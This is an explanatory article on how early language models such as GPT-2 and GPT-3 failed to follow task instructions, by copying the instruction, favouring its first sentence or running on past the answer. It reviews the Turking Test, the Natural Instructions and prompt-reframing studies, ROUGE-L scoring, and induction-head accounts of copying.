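# How language models fail to follow task instructions: copying the instruction, favouring the first one, and running on past the answer

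## What is a raw instruction, and why might a language model not follow it?

A large language model is a program that generates text. People tell it in writing what to do, such as summarise a letter, turn notes into a table, or write a question about a passage. The request and any accompanying text make up the prompt. Models do not always do what the prompt describes. Some failures are errors of knowledge or reasoning, such as a wrong date or a bad sum. In others, the model does not follow the instruction properly. It may repeat lines of the instruction instead of answering (copying the instruction), follow the first sentence and neglect the rest (first-instruction bias), or answer and then keep writing things nobody requested (running on). Researchers described these failures in 2020 and 2021, in studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models.

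The instructions in those studies were mostly raw instructions, meaning task descriptions that someone wrote for people and that a researcher then gave to a model unchanged. They come mainly from crowdwork, in which researchers who need thousands of labelled examples pay people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to write them, and send the workers written guidelines. Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, tried such guidelines on GPT-2. Under one set, from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, workers were to spend about four minutes on a paragraph, try hard to write five questions, and mark each answer with a button on the page, but GPT-2 had no such page or button. Its accuracy on all three crowdwork tasks was 0% until Efrat and Levy replaced the visual cues with written ones, and it stayed below 5% afterwards. Even in this early test, then, the instructions were not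 entirely unchanged, because the model could not score at all without some adaptation.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, developers feed the model a large collection of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model.

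This procedure treats instructions like any other text. Questions on web pages often appear in lists, so a likely continuation of one question is another. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were part of some random web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from doing what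 a user wants.

A base model may keep writing even after it gets the answer right. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline for gambling legislation, and ended with a remark about the calendar for 2009.

Base models have some information about which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, paired instructions with their own responses and with good responses to other instructions. The base model Llama-2-7B gave the matching response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than a version with instruction training (77.4%). Yet when both models wrote freely and an automatic judge compared the results,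 the base model won only 2.4% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model can rank proper responses correctly but give a higher probability to some other kind of text, such as a further request. If so, a base model has more trouble producing an answer at all than matching answers to requests.

Instruction tuning addresses this by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. The training minimises the average of −log p(response | instruction), which makes the tokens of a good response more probable when the instruction precedes them. The calculation usually leaves out the instruction's own tokens, so the model is trained to predict responses but not instructions. However, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares 525 tuned models and finds that ignoring the prompt tokens entirely is suboptimal, as is weighting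 them equally with the response tokens.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, beginning with about 13,000 prompts and human-written demonstrations. They then collected human rankings of model outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as a reward for further training. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

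The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the names imply. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), an early InstructGPT was already in service in January 2021, and much of the 2021 evidence on "GPT-3" comes from an early tuned version. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers now commonly mix instruction data into the first stage of training, so a recent "base" model may have been trained on plenty of it.

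### Where the output stops, and what examples add

A language model can always predict another token, so it needs a way to stop. The model may generate an end token, a special token that signals that the text is finished, or an external stop condition may cut the output off, for instance at a maximum length or a given string of characters. If neither happens, generation continues until the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, is full. Modern chat systems place special markers around each message, and an instruction-tuned model normally ends its reply with an end token because the responses it was trained on ended that way.

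GPT-2 rarely generated a token to mark the end of its output. Efrat and Levy therefore used a lenient "prefix rule", which counted an output as valid if it began with a valid answer, whatever came after. When Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, they stopped its output after 16 tokens (roughly a dozen English words) or at two line breaks. Such a limit cuts off nearly all the extra text from a model that would have continued for a page, so the amount of running on that a study observes depends on its settings as well as its model.

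Prompts also differ in whether they contain worked examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the input, which is the text the task is to be done on. A few-shot prompt adds some inputs with their correct outputs. A companion study by Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (2021), used up to five examples in its standard few-shot condition and as many as the model had room for in another. Examples suit a base model because they turn the task into a pattern that the correct output naturally continues. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes how a template that marks where an answer begins and ends helps a base model start and finish one, and how a fixed set of examples helps it avoid repetition and irrelevant text.

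### The Natural Instructions dataset

Both 2021 studies draw on Natural Instructions, a collection that Mishra and colleagues built from the guidelines of existing crowdsourced datasets. They obtained the guidelines and raw data from the datasets' creators and split each set of guidelines into its smallest self-contained steps. MC-TACO, a dataset of questions about time, had 19 steps. This gave them 61 tasks with 193,000 instances, each an input with its expected output. The tasks include writing questions, answering them, writing deliberately wrong answers, classifying texts and making small changes to sentences.

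Because the original guidelines differed so much in form, the team sorted each one by hand into a common set of fields. They also corrected typos and ambiguities, removed repetition and added negative examples where there were too few. The "raw" instructions had therefore been edited, but they kept the substance of what the crowdworkers had read, much of which was plainly meant for people. For example, workers on one question-writing task were told to write questions that are "easy for humans and hard for AI machines", which may motivate a worker but gives a model very little to act on.

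To test a model, the researchers joined the fields into one long text. The table lists the fields of the full instruction in order, with their content for a task about how long events last.

| Place in the prompt | Field | Content in the event-duration task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt (a one-sentence command) | Ask a question on event duration, based on the sentence |
| 2 | Definition | Event duration is how long events typically last; brushing teeth takes a few minutes |
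| 3 | Things to avoid | Questions whose answer stands in the sentence |
| 4 | Emphasis and caution | A question may have more than one correct answer |
| 5 | Negative examples, with reasons | "He spent two hours on his homework" with "How long did he do his homework?" |
| 6 | Positive examples, with reasons | "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired" with "How long did Jack play basketball?" |
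| 7 | The new input, then the label "output:" | A sentence the model has to write a question about |

The definition alone averages 65.5 tokens across the dataset, and a task has on average 4.9 positive and 2.2 negative examples. Before the new input, the model processes several paragraphs of rules and several finished input-output pairs. The text after the new input ends with "output:", and whatever the model generates next is its answer.

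These instructions were clear enough for human readers, whatever went wrong when a model received the same text. Mishra and colleagues gave independent annotators 240 instances, 20 from each of 12 tasks, and more than 96% of their responses were correct.

### Scoring by overlap

Humans can judge 240 answers, but checking every model on every task by hand is expensive. Both 2021 studies scored the models automatically with ROUGE-L, a measure that Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed in 2004 for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. It rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let LCS be the length of that series, m the number of words in the reference answer and n the number in the model's output. Then:

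- recall R = LCS / m
- precision P = LCS / n
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The parameter β sets how much weight recall gets relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula reduces to 2 × LCS / (m + n).

Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares two and scores 0.5, although it reverses who killed whom. A faithful paraphrase can score even lower. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "It is freezing today" with "The weather is cold today" and gets a score of about 0.44. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) gives sentence pairs that have the same ROUGE score but differ in quite separate ways, and concludes that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar meaning.

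The measure is still useful for detecting large differences. On a question-answering task with the same raw instruction and no special training for the task, Mishra and colleagues report 47 points out of 100 for the instruction-tuned GPT-3 and 13 for the base model, which is strong evidence of the value of instruction tuning. But a low score could come from copied instructions, wrong answers or right answers surrounded by extra text, and the score alone doesn't show which.

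### One prompt and three failures

A small invented prompt makes the problem concrete. It has three requirements: a question about the passage, a required word and a word limit.

> Write one question about the passage. Include the word "ferry". Use no more than eight words.
>
> Passage: The storm closed the harbour on Monday. The shop on the island ran out of bread before the ferry sailed again on Thursday.
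>
> Question:

Suppose the reference answer is "When did the ferry sail again?", which meets all three requirements in six words.

A model that copies the instruction might produce this:

> Include the word "ferry". Use no more than eight words.

The required word is there, but only because the instruction contained it, and there is no question. First-instruction bias looks more respectable:

> What did the shop on the island run out of?

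This is a sensible question about the passage, so the output satisfies the first sentence of the instruction. It leaves out "ferry" and has ten words. Running on starts with a perfect answer:

> When did the ferry sail again?
>
> Answer: The ferry sailed again on Thursday.
>
> Passage: The museum opened a new room in April. Visitors came from three towns, and the café stayed open late.
>
> Question: When did the museum open its new room?

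Here the output moves on to a follow-up task, answering the question, and then makes up a new passage to ask about.

With β = 1, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, all three outputs score exactly 0.25. The copied lines and the overlong question each have ten words and share two, in order, with the reference, which gives 4/16. The third output contains all six reference words but is 42 words long, which gives 12/48. If only recall counts, as in the summarisation contests for which Lin developed the measure, the third output scores 1 and the other two score 0.33. Stopping at the first line break would also raise the third output's score to 1, since only the correct question would remain. "Why was there no ferry before Thursday?" meets every requirement but scores 0.15 with β = 1, lower than any of the failures, because "ferry" is the only word it shares with the reference. Identifying which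 failure occurred requires a person or a more specific test to check the output.

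## Which failures were catalogued, and how often did each occur?

In two studies, people read the outputs and sorted the failures by hand. Efrat and Levy did this for GPT-2 in October 2020, and Mishra and colleagues did it for GPT-3 the following year, in their work on rewriting prompts. Both give percentages for named types of error. The GPT-2 percentages are mostly shares of all the outputs sampled on a task, while the GPT-3 percentages are shares of the errors that a rewritten prompt removed. A GPT-3 figure of 18% therefore does not mean that the model made that error in 18% of its outputs.

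### The Turking Test

Efrat and Levy named their test after "turkers", the workers on Mechanical Turk, and used it to see whether a language model could do a turker's work from written instructions. They ran it on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but were still waiting.

The test has three groups of tasks, each simpler than the one before. In the first, GPT-2 is given the work that Mechanical Turk workers did to build three well-known datasets. For SNLI, it must read a photo caption and write one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For SQuAD, it must write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. For NewsQA, it must write questions about a news story based on a few highlights, avoiding "why" questions and most "how" questions. The second group requires only a little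 grammar, as the model must list all the nouns in a sentence or only those that meet a condition, such as plural nouns that begin with a vowel. The third group asks for the nth word or nth character of a sentence, which a single line of code can find.

Efrat and Levy's evaluation was lenient. They tried versions of each instruction on a few inputs and kept the one that worked best. For the crowdwork tasks, they picked inputs that Mechanical Turk workers had found easy, such as SNLI captions where all five workers had agreed on every label. They accepted outputs that continued past a valid answer (the prefix rule) or opened with a preamble such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:" (the "introduction rule"). They also relaxed the tasks. An SNLI output did not have to label its three sentences, and a SQuAD output needed three questions instead of five, and no answers.

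Efrat and Levy also gave the model an advantage by trying two ways of picking each token and reporting the better result for each task. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, here 0.9. The reported results used nucleus sampling for the crowdwork tasks, where greedy decoding had scored 0% in early trials, and greedy decoding for everything else.

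| Task | Outputs scored | Accuracy | Outputs that repeat the input or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: three sentences about a photo | 500 | 0.4% | – |
| SQuAD: questions about a paragraph | 500 | 0.2% | – |
| NewsQA: questions about a news story | 500 | 4.2% | – |
| List all nouns | 100 | 9.0% | 10% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 689 | 3.5% | 30% |
| Write the nth word | 832 | 2.0% | 46% |
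| Write the nth character | 832 | 1.3% | 59% |

The lowest score, on SQuAD, was one valid output in 500. The highest score comes from nine sentences, most of them short. On the last two tasks, GPT-2 did worse than a program that ignores the sentence and always gives the same answer. Always writing "the" would be right 6.4% of the time, and always writing "e" 13.8%. Ten annotators with college degrees judged the crowdwork outputs and agreed in 98% of the cases checked, although high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every output is wrong.

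The scores do not match how hard the tasks are for a person. Writing questions about a news story is harder than finding the fourth word of a sentence, yet GPT-2 succeeded at it about twice as often. NewsQA's instructions contain a worked example and SQuAD's do not, which might explain the gap between their scores, but SNLI's instructions also contain examples and its score was close to SQuAD's. Efrat and Levy suspect that NewsQA suits a language model because it is open-ended. Any reasonable question on the topic counts, whereas a SQuAD question must have its answer in the paragraph.

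Because the crowdwork scores were so low, the paper added a more lenient measure, "form consistency". An output passes if it would be correct for some possible input. For a caption about five children playing a video game, GPT-2 wrote that a man was walking, that a man in a blue hat was walking, and that a man was sitting on a bench. These sentences don't fit that caption but would be fine for "A man wearing a hat is walking", so the output passes. In samples of 50 outputs per task, only 12% passed on SNLI, 6% on SQuAD and 22% on NewsQA, so most outputs were not even the right kind of text.

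### What GPT-2 wrote instead

Efrat and Levy read 150 outputs from each crowdwork task to find out what the model was doing. The table gives the shares they report, with a dash where they don't report one. The categories overlap, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

| Error | SNLI | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the input | 17% | 3% | 24% |
| Continuing the instructions | 19% | – | – |
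| Reusing the instruction's own example | 11% | – | 6% |
| Only vague or unrelated questions | – | 38% | 9% |
| Asking a forbidden kind of question | – | – | 49% |

Some outputs continued the input as if it were an unfinished text. Given news highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual body, GPT-2 added two more statements about apps and students instead of writing questions. This happened mostly with short inputs such as captions and highlights, and seldom with SQuAD's full paragraphs.

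Sometimes the model extended the instructions instead. After a caption about a young man and a racing game, GPT-2 advised the worker to check whether the caption reveals what the dog is doing, then added an example. The caption doesn't mention a dog, and GPT-2 apparently took it from the SNLI instructions, which use a caption about two dogs as their example. This differs from copying the instruction because the advice was new, but in both cases the model wrote more instructions instead of an answer.

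Some outputs copied sentences or details from the worked example in the instructions, and all of these outputs were wrong. One SNLI output about a woman with a pink phone included the sentences "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "There are animals outdoors", both word for word from the instructions. On NewsQA, where the worked example was about the politician Sarah Palin, GPT-2 responded to highlights about an auction by asking whether an item fitted Palin's personality.

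In SQuAD, 23% of the outputs contained only questions general enough to go with any paragraph, such as whether the passage was interesting, and another 15% contained only questions unrelated to the paragraph. The largest figure in the table is 49%, for NewsQA outputs with at least one question that the instructions explicitly ruled out, either a "why" question or one of certain "how" questions. An output with several questions was counted even if only one broke the rule, so 49% is not the share of all GPT-2's questions that did.

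On the simpler tasks, the most common error Efrat and Levy describe was repetition. The model copied the input, the whole instruction or some mixture of them, and these outputs were always wrong. The rate rose as the tasks got simpler, from 10% when listing nouns to 59% when retrieving a character. They also examined 50 repetitive outputs from each retrieval task and found that 96% of those from the character task began with the input sentence, while none from the word task did. The two instructions are almost identical, so a very small change in wording altered what the model repeated.

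These rates depend on greedy decoding, which is prone to loops, so the 59% is best read as the rate for one model under one decoding method. Other researchers had already shown that nucleus sampling reduces repetition, but it scored 0% on both noun tasks, so breaking the loops would not have produced correct answers.

Efrat and Levy reported that running on past the answer was common, but they did not count the cases because their prefix rule ignored any text after a valid answer.

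### A first count on GPT-3

Efrat and Levy thought that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. They also considered that a model might need some connection to the world beyond text. The first version of the Natural Instructions paper, from April 2021, gave some early evidence on size. Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and examined 30 outputs on each of three tasks.

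The most frequent error was "redundant content", meaning text beyond the answer. It appeared in 100% of outputs for filling in a blank, 87% for writing a science question and 100% for writing a wrong answer about how long an event lasts. Even the 16-token limit left room for extra text when the answer was a word or two. BART, a model roughly 1,200 times smaller that the researchers had trained on other tasks in the dataset, produced no redundant content on any of the three tasks. Training on short, finished answers had evidently taught BART where to stop, though it still made many other mistakes.

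GPT-3 repeated several errors from the GPT-2 study. On the wrong-answer task, 20% of its outputs copied an answer from the examples in the instruction, and 23% gave a correct answer instead of a wrong one. On the science-question task, 10% of its outputs were yes/no questions, which the researchers classed as ignoring the instructions.

Mishra and colleagues nevertheless contrasted their results with those of Efrat and Levy, because instructions raised GPT-3's scores. GPT-3's average ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.14 with only the one-sentence command and 0.24 with the full instruction. The researchers suggest that splitting the guidelines into small tasks with a common format made the difference. In their own results, however, the gain seems to come from the examples. Positive examples with no task description also scored 0.24, while adding the definition to the command raised the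 score only to 0.16. GPT-3 was good at continuing a pattern, so these averages are weak evidence of whether the rules in the instruction helped.

### The eight failures

Mishra and colleagues produced a fuller catalogue later that year, in their study of rewriting instructions. They first looked at how GPT-3 failed on one part of Natural Instructions and, in response, devised five ways to rewrite a prompt, which they call reframing. They then tried these on 12 other tasks. For the catalogue, they sampled 100 examples across various tasks and compared the outputs from the raw and reframed instructions. When the raw instruction led to a wrong output and the reframed one to a right output, they classified the original error. The table uses their names for the errors.

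| Failure | What the model does | Share of the repaired errors | Reframing that removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy instruction | Gives back lines of the instruction, when it contains specialised terms | 14% | Pattern, specialisation |
| Instance distraction | Ignores the instruction because of a detail in the input, such as a number | 7% | Pattern |
| First instruction bias | Ignores whatever comes after the first sentence of the instruction | 18% | Itemising |
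| Doing the next task | Adds unneeded text, often for a follow-up task, when the instruction is one long paragraph | 9% | Itemising, specialisation |
| Negation challenge | Fails to follow an instruction that contains a negation | 11% | Itemising |
| Multi-step task challenge | Produces a wrong output on a complex task with several steps | 17% | Decomposition |
| Conventional-task bias | Does a familiar task in place of the unusual one requested | 12% | Restraining |
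| Misconceive output format | Gets the form of the answer wrong when the instruction does not spell it out | 12% | Specialisation, restraining |

The printed outputs come from GPT3-instruct, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, so instruction tuning had not removed these errors. The copying now looked less mechanical than GPT-2's loops. In one task, the model had to write a question that needs common sense to answer, and the instruction's suggestions included "What may (or may not) be the plausible reason for an event?" The input was a short complaint from someone who had paid for shoes and not received them. GPT3-instruct wrote "What may be the plausible reason for this event?" The output is a question, but it could be asked about any passage.

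The example of first-instruction bias is a two-sentence prompt that asks for a story about John and then for a mention of Hari. The resulting story describes how happy and kind John is but never mentions Hari. A second version of the prompt asks for a story in its first sentence and names John and Hari only in later sentences. GPT3-instruct began a story about an old woman in the woods that mentions neither of them. This fits the definition, because John was left out once his name was no longer in the first sentence. However, there is only one output for each prompt, and the second story breaks off mid-sentence, so either name might still have come up later.

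"Doing the next task" is the catalogue's name for running on. In its example, GPT3-instruct was given the scientific fact that damming a river can create a lake and had to write a related fact. It wrote that dams can cause pollution, then added more lines labelled "Fact" and "Related Fact" about fossil fuels and polluted lakes.

In an example of instance distraction, the model was given a sentence saying that about 30% of a company's profit came from the United States. It was told to write a question about how long something lasts, but it asked how much of the profit came from there. In the negation example, the instruction said that a sentence should not have more than four words, and the model wrote "What is Patrick's favorite color?", which has five. The multi-step example called for two similar sentences, each with a blank that a different object would fill, but the model wrote the same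 sentence twice with no blank in either. In the example of conventional-task bias, the model was asked for an incorrect answer to a question about the US capital and gave Washington, DC.

The example for the wrong output format fits its category less clearly. The question offers four possible ages for the son of a 70-year-old man and notes that a son is always younger than his father. GPT3-instruct gave a short explanation instead of choosing an option, and concluded that the son was 71. Because the arithmetic was also wrong, this could reasonably be classed as a reasoning error.

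Some of the definitions also include a suspected cause. Copying happens "if" the instruction has specialised terms, and running on happens "when" the instruction is a long paragraph. Mishra and colleagues did not test these conditions separately, for example by removing only the specialised terms, so the definitions describe where they saw the errors and the causes remain conjecture.

### The five reframings

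Each reframing responds to one or more of these failures.

**Pattern reframing** replaces abstract description with words the output should contain. For the event-duration task, the reframed prompt omits the definition and is just an instruction to use "how long", "what is the duration" or a similar phrase in the question. GPT3-instruct then wrote "How long has Ratners been successful in the U.S.?" for the sentence about profits.

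**Itemising reframing** turns a paragraph of requirements into a list and states prohibitions as positive requirements. In one example, "It should not have more than 4 words" became a list item asking for a maximum of four, and the model wrote "What does Patrick do?" In another, the requirement for each name was put on its own line, and the story began with John and Hari going to a shop together. Because the technique makes both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one helped when a prompt needed both.

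**Decomposition reframing** breaks a task into several prompts and passes the output of one to the next. For the pair of sentences with blanks, the starting word was "fitness", and there were five prompts, one for each step. GPT3-instruct named two objects, a fitness tracker and a Pilates mat, and then wrote a sentence connecting them. It turned that sentence into a fill-in question with the tracker as its answer, changed the question so that the mat became the answer, and put the two questions together. The wording was awkward, but the output had the required structure.

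**Restraining reframing** adds a reminder of the allowed outputs. One task asks whether the answer to a question would be a number, a date or a span of text from the passage. When the question was how many years the British and French had fought, GPT3-instruct answered it instead of naming the answer type. After the researchers added a line telling it to answer number, date or span, the model wrote "Number". With the same line, it wrote "Span" for a question about when an art installation was completed, which is an allowed label but a doubtful one for a question that begins with "when".

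**Specialisation reframing** replaces a generic command such as "answer the following question" with a description of the operation the task requires. In the example about the son's age, the new instruction was to select one of the options, with a note that the answer would be smaller or larger than the number in the question. GPT3-instruct chose 40.

### How much reframing helped

Mishra and colleagues measured the effect on the 12 tasks with ROUGE-L, this time on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives GPT3-instruct's scores on each type of task, with five worked examples in the prompt and with none.

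| Type of task | Raw, five examples | Reframed, five examples | Raw, no examples | Reframed, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 43 | 55 | 31 | 52 |
| Answering questions | 54 | 72 | 34 | 46 |
| Classification | 44 | 65 | 39 | 63 |
| Writing wrong answers | 21 | 30 | 14 | 25 |
| Small changes to a text | 70 | 80 | 69 | 80 |
| Verification | 32 | 48 | 13 | 39 |
| Average | 44 | 58 | 33 | 50 |

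Reframing the prompt raises scores by 14 points with examples and 17 without, and every type of task improved in both conditions. A reframed prompt with no examples averaged 50, against 44 for a raw prompt with five. It matched a raw prompt with 32 examples for which the researchers had picked the best arrangement of fields. A raw prompt with five examples and the best arrangement scored 47. BART averaged 67 after training on 5,000 examples of each task.

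The same rewritten prompts also helped other models, with average few-shot gains of 12.5% across the GPT-3 models and 6.7% across the GPT-2 models, according to the published abstract by Mishra and colleagues. The smaller gain for GPT-2 is unsurprising, since one of the authors wrote the prompts while trying them out on GPT3-instruct. Even so, GPT-2's improvement suggests that the rewriting did more than exploit the quirks of one model.

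Reframed instructions were usually shorter than the raw ones, but length does not fully explain the improvement, because the tasks whose instructions shrank most did not consistently improve the most. Among the reframing techniques, specialisation contributed most to answering questions, restraining to classification, and pattern and decomposition to writing questions.

Some of the gain in ROUGE-L points may not reflect better answers, because ROUGE-L counts shared words and pattern reframing gives the model phrases that are likely to occur in the reference answers. Instructing the model to write "how long" will raise the overlap with a reference question that begins "How long", even if the rest of the question is poor. Extra words also lower the score sharply when the right answer is a single label. With β = 1, a correct one-word label scores 100 out of 100 on its own but about 18 inside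 a ten-word sentence. Some of the gain on classification could therefore come from shorter answers rather than better classification.

The same study compared reframing with calibration, which leaves the instructions unchanged. The researchers put "N/A" in place of the input, recorded which outputs GPT3-instruct favoured anyway, and corrected for that preference on the real inputs. Calibration raised the classification score from 44 to 58, two-thirds of the gain from reframing. Much of the trouble on those tasks seems to have been a standing preference for certain labels, which is hard to describe as a failure to understand the instruction. On tasks that involved writing or answering questions, calibration slightly lowered the scores, so it could not replace reframing there.

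The reframed prompts had also received more work than the raw ones. One author rewrote the instructions by looking at five development examples per task and testing versions on GPT3-instruct, which took about 15 minutes for each task and type of reframing. The raw instructions received no such tuning beyond the choice of arrangement. Reframing clearly improved the prompts, but the experiment does not show whether another person following the same five guidelines would gain as much, or how much the same time spent on trial and error without the guidelines would have achieved.

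### How far to trust the eight percentages

Of the 100 sampled examples, reframing the instructions corrected 24 wrong answers, made 4 right answers wrong and left 31 wrong. The raw instructions therefore failed in 55 cases and the reframed ones in 35. The eight failure types cover only the 24 errors that reframing corrected, fewer than half of the 55 from the raw instructions.

If the shares apply to those 24 outputs, copying made up about 3 of every 100 outputs, first-instruction bias about 4 and running on about 2. These are minimum rates, because the 31 remaining errors may include more of these failures. Mishra and colleagues sorted the remaining errors instead by why reframing had not worked. They attributed 78% to problems that needed a separate breakdown for each input, and 22% to unbalanced examples that outweighed the instruction. An output that copied the instruction both before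 and after reframing could be in either group, and would not appear in the catalogue as copying.

The selection also favours errors that the five techniques can fix. Itemising accounts for 29% to 38% of the total, depending on how one divides the failure it shares with specialisation. That share partly reflects GPT-3's behaviour and partly the researchers' choice of remedies. If the researchers hadn't tried splitting tasks into steps, "multi-step task challenge" would probably have a much smaller share, because those errors would have stayed among the unrepaired ones. Splitting tasks also caused all four of the new errors, when a mistake in an early step carried over into later ones.

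Five of the eight percentages also cannot be shares of 24 outputs. One output in 24 is about 4.2%, so the possible shares, after rounding, are 4%, 8%, 12% or 13%, 17%, 21% and so on. The 17% and the two shares of 12% fit, but 7%, 9%, 11%, 14% and 18% do not. The eight figures add up to 100, which suggests that each counted error received one label. Perhaps the researchers counted several errors in some outputs, or classified a larger set than the 100 examples they mention. They do not explain the count, so a reader cannot tell whether the difference between 18% for first-instruction bias and 14% for copying reflects one output or many.

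Some outputs would have been hard to label in any case. On another attempt at the fact about damming a river, GPT3-instruct wrote a line about fish and water levels, repeated versions of it, and then began to reproduce the instruction, "Write a fact related to the given fact." Because the model copied the instruction after running on past the answer, the output could be labelled as either copying or doing the next task. With so few errors, a handful of such choices could reorder the table.

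### What the two catalogues share

Copying occurs in both studies. GPT-2 often repeated only the whole input or instruction, while GPT3-instruct tended to adapt a line of the instruction into something that resembled an answer. The input also distracted both models from the task. In the GPT-2 study, the model continued the input as a text, and in the GPT-3 study it picked up a striking detail, such as a percentage, and wrote about that. Both models also had trouble with prohibitions. A forbidden question appeared in 49% of NewsQA outputs, and negation was involved in 11% of repaired errors, but these figures can't show whether GPT-3 obeyed prohibitions better because one is a share of outputs and the other a share of repaired errors.

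Running on also appears in both studies, although only the second names it and gives a figure. The 9% in this later catalogue is far lower than the 87% to 100% of outputs that contained redundant content in the earlier GPT-3 test. The figures are compatible because the 9% is a share of repaired errors from a sample covering various tasks, whereas the GPT-3 test counted any extra text on three tasks with short answers.

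First-instruction bias appears only in the second catalogue. It could hardly have shown up in the first, because it is visible only when a model follows the first instruction and neglects the second, and GPT-2 seldom followed the first. The nearest result is the drop from 9.0% to 3.5% when Efrat and Levy added a condition to the noun task. They do not report how often GPT-2 made the error this bias would predict, listing all the nouns and ignoring the condition.

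The later catalogue of eight failures omits reuse of the instruction's example, although both Efrat and Levy and the first Natural Instructions paper had counted it. It also omits questions so vague that they would suit any passage, unless they also echo the instruction, as the question about the missing shoes does. But it is broader in one respect, because it includes unusual tasks, such as writing a wrong answer on purpose, where a model can fail by being helpful in the ordinary way.

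GPT3-instruct, the model in the later study, is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and received instruction training. The guidelines also changed, from whole crowdwork assignments to small tasks in a fixed format, often with several examples. GPT3-instruct's errors look closer to real attempts at the task than GPT-2's do, but we can't tell from either study which of these changes was responsible.

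## Why do models copy the instruction into their output?

Copying takes at least four forms, which probably have different causes. A model may repeat the instruction word for word, as GPT-2 often did on the simplest tasks in the Turking Test. It may write more instructions in the same style, as GPT-2 did when it gave advice about a dog that the caption never mentioned. It may reuse the worked example in the prompt, as with the puppies and the stick. Many recent models also restate the question before answering it, which is often harmless and can help.

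When a base model writes further instructions, it may be continuing a page of guidelines with more guidelines, which needs no copying mechanism. Word-for-word repetition needs a separate explanation, and researchers have traced parts of it to the training text, components inside the model and the way software picks each token.

### Repetition in ordinary text

People often repeat words when they write. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted 300 cases of repeated word pairs from Wikipedia articles. Almost half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter related to the text's topic, and about a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When the researchers hid the first occurrence of a topic phrase from GPT-2, the model gave the later one a noticeably lower probability. A model therefore predicts ordinary text better if it can reuse words from earlier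 in the document, and training reinforces this.

To see whether repetition in training text leads to repetitive output, Li and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that are repeats:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs / number of all word pairs)

They sorted training texts by this score into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each. Models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. This correlation doesn't show that repetition was the cause, since repetitive texts may differ from others in other ways. So the researchers also trained a model on the full Wikipedia dataset while randomly hiding repeated sequences, which forced the model to predict the next word without them. With greedy decoding, rep-2 in the model's output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%, against 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced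 it only to 38.3%.

The comparison with random words is good causal evidence that learning from repeated words makes output repetitive. But the treated model also became worse at predicting real text, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 22.0 to 28.3.

### How an induction head copies

Modern language models consist of layers, and most layers contain many attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head draws information from some of the earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe heads that complete a sequence the model has already processed. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A has now appeared again, an induction head makes B more probable:

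[A] [B] … [A] → [B]

Two attention heads in different layers work together to copy the instruction. Suppose a model is given the earlier ferry prompt, which contains the line "Include the word 'ferry'", and has just generated "Include".

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it. The token "the" in the instruction therefore carries the information that "Include" came just before.
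2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that followed "Include" and finds "the".
3. It raises the probability of "the" as the next token.
4. If the model generates "the", the same steps favour "word", and so on along the line.

The word "the" occurs several times in the prompt, including before "passage", "harbour" and "island", so matching it alone does not identify which word to copy next. Under Olsson and colleagues' definition, an induction head can match several recent tokens, and "Include the" occurs only once. This rule of matching and copying works for any tokens, even random ones, so the model can copy the sentence without having seen it in training.

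This account doesn't explain why the model copies the first word. Something else has to make "Include" probable at the start of the answer, perhaps the base model's tendency to carry on with more instructions. The rule does suggest why a model might reuse the answer from a worked example. If the label "output:" comes before the example's answer and also ends the prompt, the rule favours repeating that answer because it followed the label earlier. None of the studies described here traced GPT-2's copied instructions or examples to particular heads, so both explanations are plausible applications of the mechanism, not findings.

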